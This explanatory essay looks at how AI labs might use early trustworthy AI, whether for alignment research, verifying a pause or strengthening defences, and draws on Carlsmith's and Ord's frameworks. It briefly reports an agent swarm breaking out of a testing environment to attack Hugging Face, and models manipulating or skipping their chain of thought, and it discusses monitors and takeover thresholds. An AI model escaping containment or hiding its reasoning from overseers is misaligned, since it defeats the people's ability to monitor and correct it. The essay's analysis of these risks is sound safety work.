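# Buying time or achieving security: what AI laboratories and researchers want early trustworthy AI for

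## Early trustworthy AI and the three uses proposed for it

Early trustworthy AI means AI systems that are not superintelligent but are capable enough to do important safety work and reliable enough for people to delegate it to them. Many plans for surviving more advanced AI depend on a period in which such systems exist, but their proponents disagree about how to use it. Some would use it to make the next, more capable systems safe, and then their successors. Others would use it to maintain a long international pause in AI development. A third group would use it to strengthen the world's defences until neither a human attacker with AI nor an AI acting by itself can win.

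A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. Developers train such a system on enormous quantities of data instead of programming its behaviour rule by rule, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as "grown more than designed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers, or humanity, intend. This is hard partly because developers do not write the goals in directly, so a model can pass their tests and still have learned something other than what they wanted.

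Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop or correct them. People worry most about losing control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work), because such a system could presumably outplan anyone who tried to control it.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a progress report from November, applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement has begun in OpenAI's sense but not in the strict sense,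 and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that the strict form has begun.

### Why there might be such a stage

An AI system that matches human specialists should be useful for safety work some time before AI could defeat humanity. Human specialists already test whether a training method makes a model more honest, find flaws in network software, and work out how an inspector could tell what a data centre is computing, yet none of them could overpower everybody else. AI labour would also be plentiful. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) lists speed and copying in large quantities among its advantages. He treats safe access to such labour, short of full superintelligence, as one of several intermediate goals that a strategy could aim for.

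The gap may be narrower than a comparison with a single specialist suggests. A thousand copies working together can do things that one cannot, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. AI systems also gain abilities unevenly. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working on their own succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness would be good news if research skills came early and attack skills came late, but at least one attack skill seems to have come early. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks models already surpass people at breaking into and out of computer systems.

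The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, doubts that there will be a distinct stage between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the deployment of powerful agents at scale. He also expects safety to require many overlapping layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure, before and after deployment, rather than a single brilliant insight that an AI scientist could find. His first point has held up only in part. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased models that the company built over about six months, so a laboratory can have better AI researchers than the public has, at least for a while. But that lead is a matter of months, and Anthropic sells powerful agents to the public in the meantime. Barak's second point weakens the hope that a burst of secluded research will solve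 alignment, but it fits rather well with the idea of using AI to work on the world's defences.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The laboratories' own figures show AI doing a large and growing part of their research under human direction. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and worked with people on more than 90 per cent of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, explains that "leads" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic counted no part of the work as fully autonomous. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including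 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September one, gives its agents' unaided success rate in October as 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Both companies have also paused some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

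In capability, these systems already partly count as early trustworthy AI. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives further details from OpenAI's November report. OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from 0.5, but the company's specialists credit people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models. One specialist thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last. Safety research needs that kind of judgement as much as other research does.

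Trustworthiness is further off. Anthropic screens every action its agents take before it happens. In August, according to figures in The Business Times, the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or what the screening missed, but a company that fully trusted its agents would not need to check every action. Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

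### Why the stage may be short

The stage can end when AI outgrows what its developers know how to make safe, a limit that Carlsmith calls their safety range. The best outside evidence on how fast this could happen comes from METR, a non-profit AI evaluator that spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

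At 1.9 times the old pace, a stage that would once have taken two years takes a little under thirteen months. But that number may not be reliable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models, which would lengthen the same stage to about seventeen months. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research and added that it is hard to say exactly how much,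 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

If AI progress doubled in speed and then held steady, it would be easier to manage than if it kept accelerating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, so that better AI brings still better AI sooner, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully by itself, to the most important stages of training a model.

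Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that extrapolations of this kind start from the wrong data. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. He finds that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than influential forecasts implied. If he is right, the stage starts later and lasts longer. His evidence and METR's can both be sound, since his concerns messy work and METR's mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. That would be a problem for safety, because AI would speed up the parts of capabilities research where progress can be scored, but help less with questions that nobody knows how to mark, such as whether a model is hiding something.

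The stage could also end if people can no longer tell whether an AI system is trustworthy, however fast its capabilities grow. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki reports that the newest models can manipulate this text and sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any. As a result, in the words Kahn quotes, the ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Developers would then have weaker grounds for using a system even if it were as trustworthy as its predecessor.

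The Decoder describes several futures that Anthropic has sketched. The trend may stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely. Efficiency may keep rising while people control the direction, or AI may reach full recursive self-improvement. The stage of early trustworthy AI would be long if the trend stalled and probably very short under full recursive self-improvement.

### A thousand AI researchers for one year

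Suppose a laboratory has a thousand trustworthy AI researchers for one year. Each works at the level of a good human scientist, and the laboratory has sound reasons to rely on what it produces. After that year, this laboratory or a competitor will be able to build something much more capable. A thousand is a modest number. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, so a laboratory today already has enough agents but lacks the judgement and trust that this scenario assumes.

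One proposed use is automated alignment research, in which the laboratory has its AIs align the next model. They would devise training methods, search the new model for unintended goals, and try to break each other's proposed safeguards. Advocates of this approach see early AI as a first step, since a well-aligned successor could help align the model after it. To succeed, the next model would have to pursue the goals its developers intended, and they would need strong evidence of this before using it. The approach would also have to keep working for each later model, up to and including superintelligence.

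Or the researchers could build the means to verify an international pause. A government that stops its own laboratories wants to know that its rivals have stopped theirs, which requires ways to detect undeclared training runs and to inspect data centres without exposing commercial or military secrets. Carlsmith lists negotiation, monitoring and enforcement among the tasks where AI labour could help make a global pause possible. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Success would mean that every state able to build frontier AI accepts limits and that the others would catch any cheating early enough to respond. For the pause to be durable, the limits would have to hold for years or decades, through changes of government and public mood.

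The third possibility is to use the thousand to strengthen the world's defences. They could find and repair flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on, and design better detection of new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. If this succeeded, an attacker with powerful AI, or an AI system acting by itself, would find few weaknesses to exploit in the things people depend on to live. The result would be a lasting defensive equilibrium, in which defence stays ahead of attack even though dangerous AI exists somewhere in the world.

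OpenAI gives both alignment and defence as reasons for automating research. Pachocki says the need to build defensive systems is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, although he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. Kahn finds this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That objection is fair if only the next model can build the defences, but much weaker if existing models can. The case for early trustworthy AI depends on AI being able to do a great deal of useful work before it becomes dangerous.

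A laboratory can pursue more than one use, and Carlsmith recommends working towards many intermediate goals at once. But all of them compete with work on making AI more capable. The Business Times reports that safety work received only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. Even so, at the 12 per cent share, a laboratory would have its thousand researchers work on the three uses for about six weeks of the year.

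A thousand researchers also do not produce a thousand times the progress of one. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models, however, improved only about twice as fast as before. The comparison is loose, since the polls concern the newest model and the measured speed covers a whole year, but some of the difference must come from steps that AI does not accelerate. One of those steps at Anthropic is human review of code, which The Next Web describes as the new constraint. Work that is valuable only if people can trust it will probably need at least as much review.

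At the end of the year, the laboratory might have a method that has worked on one model, an agreement that lasts as long as its members keep to it, or many fixes for the attacks that somebody thought of. Any of these might only buy time, postponing a danger without removing its cause. Or it might lead to what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security, in which the total remaining risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is low and stays low. Carlsmith points out that reaching an intermediate goal leaves open where one goes from there, and the case for each use depends on the answer to that question.

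## What separates buying time from achieving security

A measure that only buys time lowers the risk of catastrophe while it is in force, and the risk returns to roughly its earlier level when the measure ends. *What is existential security?* (Aird, 2020) takes existential security to mean that the total risk of existential catastrophe across all time is low. This is a strict condition, because even a small risk accumulates if it never goes away. The total includes all three kinds of existential catastrophe described in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020): human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues but is stuck in a terrible form.

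Ord divides the work of achieving existential security into two parts, in passages that *What is existential security?* quotes. Humanity has to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger, and protect that potential with lasting safeguards. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. Buying time can preserve humanity's potential, but it can't protect that potential unless somebody uses the time to build the safeguards.

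Reaching existential security is the first of three phases in Ord's strategy for humanity. The second, which he calls the Long Reflection, is a period for working out what sort of future would be best, and the third is bringing that future about. People who disagree about what superintelligence should eventually be used for, or whether it should exist at all, could therefore still agree on wanting existential security first. Ord thinks that eliminating all risk is impossible and that aiming to do so might be counterproductive, so he proposes a risk budget for humanity's entire future, which each generation should use sparingly.

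### Adding up yearly risks

Let h(t) be the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T years is then a product:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of those risks. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival sinks towards zero, no matter how small each year's risk is. If the sum has a limit, and no single year is certain to be fatal, the chance of survival levels off above zero and never falls below 1 − H. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives the same condition for continuous risk, showing that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the risk curve is finite.

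Three illustrative cases, with invented numbers, show how much this matters. The percentages in the table are chances of survival.

| Illustrative case | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk: 1% every year | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Delayed risk: ten years without risk, then 1% every year | 100% | 40% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Shrinking risk: 1% in the first year, then a tenth less each year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

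Ten risk-free years raise the chance of surviving a century from 37 per cent to 40 per cent, a relative gain of about 11 per cent. The relative gain is the same at every later date, but the chance of survival still falls towards zero. In the case where the yearly risk shrinks, which is Ord's example with years in place of centuries, the risks add up to only 10 per cent, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90 per cent.

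For the first eighteen years, though, the delay looks better than the shrinking risk. After fifteen years, the chance of having survived is 95 per cent under the delay and 92 per cent under the shrinking risk, so a government that compared the two policies then might well conclude that the delay was safer. A good record over a decade or two is therefore weak evidence that a policy has produced security.

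*What is existential security?* points out that the risk could stay constant rather than keep falling, if it were tiny enough. If humanity could survive for another trillion years, a risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1 per cent. But nobody has suggested that AI policy could bring the yearly risk close to that level and keep it there, so in practice security requires a risk that keeps falling for a long time. Ord thinks this may take less effort than one would expect, because some work, such as founding institutions that manage existential risk, lowers the risk in many later periods at once. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

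Yearly risk is an awkward measure of some of the danger from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being in a technological state, such as a world with nuclear weapons, from the risk of the transition to a new one. If the first superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whenever somebody builds it, a ten-year delay moves the spike in h(t) by ten years without making it smaller. Waiting helps against this kind of danger only if the chance of catastrophe falls in the meantime, or if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

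### Whether the risk can fall far enough

The value of buying time depends a lot on how safe the world is afterwards. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In that model, removing all of this century's risk gains the expected value of only one extra century, because the risk returns to its old level in the next. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad then supposes that humanity is in a "time of perils", with a 20 per cent risk per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century after that. The same cut of a tenth is now worth about 16 centuries, because surviving the dangerous period leads to a long and much safer one.

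Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect existential risk to fall. People usually think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will probably be more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. He finds the hope that humanity will become wise enough to cope "thin on details". He also argues that the largest countries each contain at least a twentieth of the people at stake already. Even if all nations acted as one, those countries would therefore consider existential risk at most twenty times as important as they do now, but the risk would need to fall by a much larger factor.

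He takes more seriously an economic argument from an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, that richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption. He objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the worst risks come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection, and it probably does. But their optimistic result relies on a planner who chooses how much risk society runs, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently extreme policy failure could reverse their conclusion. With several companies and at least two great powers racing each other, there is no such planner.

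Thorstad explicitly sets aside the argument that AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Most hopes for early trustworthy AI resemble this argument, although many involve no single entity. His doubts about wisdom and wealth are good reasons not to expect security to come by itself, but they don't settle what a large supply of trustworthy AI labour could do.

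### Two tests for a proposal

Two questions help sort proposals without estimating h(t). The first is what happens when the measure lapses. If the danger returns at its old size, the measure has bought time. The second is whether the measure still works against more capable AI, since a safeguard can stay in place and still weaken as the systems it guards against improve.

A six-month pause in training frontier models fails the lapse test almost by definition. In the seventh month, the laboratories start the training runs they had planned, perhaps with more chips and better algorithms than when they stopped. The capability test hardly applies, because the pause is meant to prevent more capable models from appearing while it lasts. Any lasting value has to come from what people do during those six months.

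A treaty can last much longer, but only if its members keep choosing to stay in it. Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer or stop AI development when safety requires it. In an essay on the subject, he mentions that members might pull out of a treaty because of changes in political leadership. If a treaty had, for illustration, a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would more likely than not collapse within 23 years. A treaty can also fail without anyone announcing it. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years in violation of a convention that had no effective means of verification.

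A treaty protects against more capable AI by preventing it from being built. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous project needs, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working. Carlsmith proposes limits that tighten over time. The same problem affects any long agreement, including the international halt proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes developing superintelligence under present conditions.

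Repaired software does well on the lapse test. If a government pays for AI systems to find and fix the flaws in hospital networks and then cancels the programme, the fixed flaws stay fixed. Programmers will keep writing code with new flaws, so the benefit wears off, but it doesn't vanish overnight as the benefit of a pause does. The capability test is harder to pass, because a more capable attacker may find flaws that the repairing systems couldn't detect, or may leave the software alone and deceive the people who run it. A mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw does better on this test, because it holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the hardware and the people behave as the proof assumes. A defensive equilibrium would need protection of this sort for most of what people depend on to live.

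One can apply the capability test too strictly. Carlsmith imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old phone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over. He warns that planning mainly for that case would push people towards highly coercive and centralised world government, which has many dangers of its own. A fairer version of the test would cover the AI systems likely to exist while the safeguard is supposed to work.

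Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* explains why an aligned superintelligence might not keep people safe even for the next few decades. A rogue AI may already be loose. The developer of the aligned system may have too little of the world's power compared with less careful rivals, or its safety methods may be too slow or expensive to keep using while the race continues. Under the lapse test, another concern is that the owners could retrain the system, or thieves could copy it and remove its safeguards.

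An aligned superintelligence has an advantage over a treaty or a repaired program on the capability test, because it can help make its own successors safe. Carlsmith relies on this to leave the problem of aligning the most powerful AI that could ever exist to people who already have safe superintelligent help. If the system tells them that it cannot find a safe way to go further, he reasons, humans alone would not have found one either. His reasoning is fair, but it means that restraint may still be necessary after alignment succeeds.

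A decision never to build superintelligence would pass both tests if it were permanent. But somebody would have to enforce it every year, so it has the weaknesses of a treaty with no end date. Carlsmith expects efforts at restraint to be too imperfect for this option to be available. He also thinks a permanent version would need correspondingly restrictive enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and plausibly dangerous. Enforcement could go badly enough to produce the unrecoverable dystopia on Ord's list, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

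Even a ban on superintelligence that everyone obeyed would leave other existential risks in place. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1 per cent a year for existential risk from sources other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 37 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more generally that if technology stops for good at a level that carries some risk, the risk continues indefinitely and a catastrophe must eventually happen. They compare this to a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, so that it faces the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe. But their argument is against stopping all technology, and a ban on superintelligence is much narrower. Vaccines, arms control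 and less capable AI could all continue to reduce the other risks while the ban held. No one knows whether they would reduce them enough without superintelligence.

### Victory and costly non-failure

Carlsmith sorts good outcomes differently, by what people have to give up. His two goals are "Safety", which means avoiding a loss-of-control scenario, and "Benefits", which means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as much faster progress in medicine. He calls achieving both "victory" and achieving Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure". He aims for victory but thinks people should accept costly non-failure if they have to.

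The distinction between victory and costly non-failure is separate from the distinction between achieving security and buying time. By Carlsmith's definition of victory, somebody can have safe access to superintelligence today and still face a loss of control next year because a competitor was careless. Costly non-failure might also last, if the world found a stable way of living without superintelligence. Carlsmith observes that, in a sense, people already have Safety without Benefits, while the threat of losing control remains. For any strategy that gives up the benefits, he therefore asks whether it is sustainable, and he adds that the same question arises for strategies that obtain them.

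Victory also doesn't require building superintelligent agents. People might get most of the same benefits from narrower AI systems, fast AI that is only somewhat better than human experts, or emulations of human brains on computers. Carlsmith calls it "avoiding" the alignment problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, "handling" it if people build them but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, and "solving" it if people become able to use their main abilities safely. Early trustworthy AI could thus contribute to a victory without ever having a superintelligent successor, although Carlsmith concentrates on solving the problem because he thinks people may well build such agents soon.

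Some of the benefits matter for safety as well as for comfort. Carlsmith uses the term "transition benefits" for the help that AI could give with getting through the arrival of advanced AI, including designing safer successors and improving coordination between governments. A strategy that gives up this help may make its own position harder to maintain. He grants that AI short of superintelligence might supply enough of it to improve the situation radically, which is the main hope behind early trustworthy AI. To the extent that it can, the choice between safety now and superintelligent help later is less stark.

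Ord's standard is stricter than Carlsmith's in one important way. Carlsmith's Safety concerns only AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers, and his Benefits require only that some humans be able to use superintelligence well, even if they don't. A dictator who used an obedient superintelligence to rule forever would satisfy both definitions. Carlsmith says he narrowed them on purpose, to keep to the technical problem. For Ord, the same outcome could be an existential catastrophe. A plan that achieves victory in Carlsmith's sense has therefore dealt with one large source of existential risk, but may have left another untouched or made it worse.

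### Whether the difference is only one of degree

One might object that the distinction between buying time and achieving security is not sharp. No protection lasts forever, and even existential security leaves some risk. Ord says that existential security is ultimately about reducing total risk by as many percentage points as possible, and he thinks people can preserve and protect in parallel. By that measure, a year of delay and a year of alignment research both reduce risk, and one should prefer whichever reduces it more. Delay can also produce security if people use it well, so it seems wrong to treat a pause that gives researchers time to solve alignment as mere postponement.

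Much of this is right. Suppose that safety research cuts the yearly risk by a tenth each year, as in the third case of the table, and that a pause removes all risk for the first ten years. If research continues at its usual pace during the pause, the yearly risk falls from 1 per cent to about 0.35 per cent by the time development resumes. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 96.6 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent from research alone. Without a pause, nearly two-thirds of the total risk falls in the first decade, so a ten-year pause removes the most risk then. The example is again only illustrative, and it ignores the drawbacks of delay.

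If no useful research happens during the pause, however, the risk starts at 1 per cent when development resumes and shrinks from there, and the chance of surviving for ever is 90.5 per cent, the same as without the pause. The ten-year pause therefore raises the chance of survival by about six percentage points or not at all, depending on how people use the time. A pause could even delay the progress it was meant to allow if it bans work with advanced systems and researchers can learn how to make those systems safe only by working with them.

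For this reason Carlsmith asks of capability restraint, "But time for what?" His main answer is alignment research, done substantially by AI because human researchers are few and slow. He also mentions raising human intelligence, preparing society for advanced AI, and strengthening the restraint regime itself. A method for aligning AI would still be available after a pause ended, whereas a stronger inspection body would mostly prolong the pause, which is valuable only if something else is making progress in the meantime.

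Humanity could still reach security without any single measure that lasts. Carlsmith distrusts plans that try to "solve the whole future" in advance, and would rather put the people who come next in a better position to deal with their own problems. Ord, too, says existential security doesn't require foreseeing every danger, if humanity is set on a course where it takes new risks seriously as they arise. A long series of temporary measures could achieve this if each period passes on a lower risk than it inherited. If each period passes on the same risk, the series is the constant case in the table, however many times people renew the measures.

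## Carlsmith's framework for using AI labour to improve safety

If each generation of AI helps people prepare for the next, more capable one, a series of temporary measures could leave less risk at each step. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues for using AI labour in this way as much as possible. He uses the title phrase for any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to make civilisation better at dealing with the alignment problem, without assuming that human researchers must first make radical progress. The essay builds on a simple model from *Paths and waystations*, an earlier essay in the same series. In the introduction to the series, Carlsmith ranks the safety, effectiveness and scale of such labour among the most important influences on the outcome that people can still control.

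### The capability frontier and the safety range

A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could develop or deploy safely. Carlsmith treats power as a single number that covers both a system's skills and what its developer lets it do. The developer avoids disaster as long as its capability frontier stays within its safety range. What counts as safe depends on a chosen standard, such as a maximum probability of failure. A laboratory that tolerates a 1 per cent chance of disaster therefore has a wider safety range than one that uses the same methods but tolerates only 0.1 per cent.

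Carlsmith names three "security factors" that keep the capability frontier inside the safety range. Safety progress widens the range and makes it easier to build a given level of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next step would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when the next step would be unsafe. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Even with an excellent heat lamp, explorers could still step in slime that their torch was too weak to show.

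How much of each factor the world needs depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Carlsmith calls the technical facts that determine this, such as which kinds of training produce AI that schemes against its developers, the "problem profile". The overall chance of failure is a sum over all the possible profiles:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure given that profile)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the chance of failure is 5 per cent if it is easy and 80 per cent if it is hard. The overall chance of failure is then 42.5 per cent. Removing all the risk in the easy case would lower this by only 2.5 percentage points, whereas cutting the risk in the hard case from 80 to 60 per cent would lower it by ten. Carlsmith is disturbed by how many approaches to alignment seem to imply that "our plan is to die" if the problem is hard.

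The model is weakest where several developers compete. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader named John objected that Carlsmith refers to "the" safety range, although every developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. He also found the concept ambiguous, because the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than what it could deploy safely given how large companies really behave. He asked, too, who evaluates the risk and how the results reach decision-makers.

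Carlsmith replied that *Paths and waystations* does discuss multiple actors and lists these complications among the things it leaves out. He had tried more elaborate versions and preferred the simple one. He thought specifying who evaluates the risk would add too much detail. The earlier essay also describes connections between developers, such as published safety research, shared tests, regulation and the general state of the world's defences.

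That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but the omission matters for strategy. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving their safety range in a given year, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one did. A single careful developer can slow down to spend more time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until its competitors catch up.

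### What AI labour could do for each factor

Carlsmith lists many tasks for AI, some of which AI already does. The table gives his main examples.

| Security factor | Possible work for AI |
|---|---|
| Safety progress | Propose, criticise and test alignment ideas; find software flaws or prove their absence; detect rogue AI activity; block attempts by AI to manipulate people; develop fast diagnostics, vaccines and other protection against engineered diseases |
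| Risk evaluation | Design and run tests of dangerous capabilities; write and check safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough); build deliberately flawed models for study; forecast the effects of further development |
| Capability restraint | Advise developers; negotiate agreements and design credible commitments; monitor chips; carry out inspections that protect secrets; help with export controls and regulation; explain the risks to the public |

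Carlsmith's framework covers all three uses of early trustworthy AI. He classes automated alignment research, which he considers the most important application, as safety progress, and helping a durable pause to hold as capability restraint. He also counts strengthening the world's defences as safety progress, because a developer can safely build a more capable AI if the world around it is harder to attack. In this framework, defence is therefore mainly a way to widen the safety range, and a lasting defensive equilibrium is not a separate goal.

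These uses can also interfere with one another. Under a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, rival states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Carlsmith points out that some of the milder versions rely on cyberattacks, so better cybersecurity for everyone would weaken the threat.

AI labour probably won't help all three factors equally. Forecasting is a promising part of risk evaluation because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which helps both to train a forecasting system and to judge it. Restraint depends much more on what people decide to do. A better inspection system is useful to governments that already want an agreement, but it can't create the political will for one. Carlsmith concedes that if the world could already pause and mostly lacks that will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help by itself.

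Carlsmith lists ways in which AI already helps with alignment. Another reader noticed that nearly all of them limit what an AI can do (Carlsmith's "option control") and hardly any shape what it wants ("motivation control"). Carlsmith doubts that option control would be enough to contain a superintelligence. If he is right, monitoring and containment mostly buy time, since they weaken as AI improves. A reliable way to shape an AI's motivations would be more likely to provide lasting security, but AI has so far contributed less to developing one.

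### Two feedback loops

AI labour also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, so Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI does more and better capabilities research, which leads to still more capable AI. In the AI safety feedback loop, people use safe AI labour to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI labour to strengthen the factors further.

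The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Outpacing it requires the safety range to grow fast enough that the frontier always stays within it. Restraining it requires risk evaluation and capability restraint to become good enough that developers hold back when they need to. Most plausible plans combine the two, but Carlsmith notes in a footnote that stopping the frontier also stalls the safety loop, because safety researchers stop getting better AI. In a very long pause, they might have to do their hardest work with AI labour no better than when the pause began.

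Suppose that a laboratory's safety range extends twelve months of ordinary progress beyond its frontier, and that both normally advance at the same speed. If AI then doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.2 times as fast, the gap shrinks by 0.8 months every month, and the frontier leaves the safety range after fifteen months. If AI doubled the speed of both, the gap would stay at twelve months. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Carlsmith worries so much about alignment research that remains limited by human labour. In that case, he expects that AI will fairly quickly become too capable to control, unless the world sustains a large amount of restraint.

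### The sweet spot

Some levels of capability would be much better than others for doing this work. Carlsmith defines a "sweet spot" by two conditions:

- Frontier AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically, if people can get it to apply those capabilities.
- Given people's countermeasures, AI has no way of disempowering humanity with a non-trivial chance of success.

Better monitoring and cybersecurity raise the upper limit, which is the level of capability at which AI could take over. The lower limit depends on the task. AI might be good enough to help negotiators, for example, before it is good enough to do alignment research.

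The world may already be near the lower limit of the sweet spot. AI does much of the laboratories' research under human direction, though people still supply most of the core ideas. July's attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near disempowering humanity, but it showed that countermeasures can fail even at this level of AI capability. Carlsmith acknowledges the worry that it may be hard to tell when one is in the sweet spot.

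He outlines a strategy in five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better countermeasures.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Learn to get useful safety work out of frontier AI.
4. Do a huge amount of that work.
5. "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

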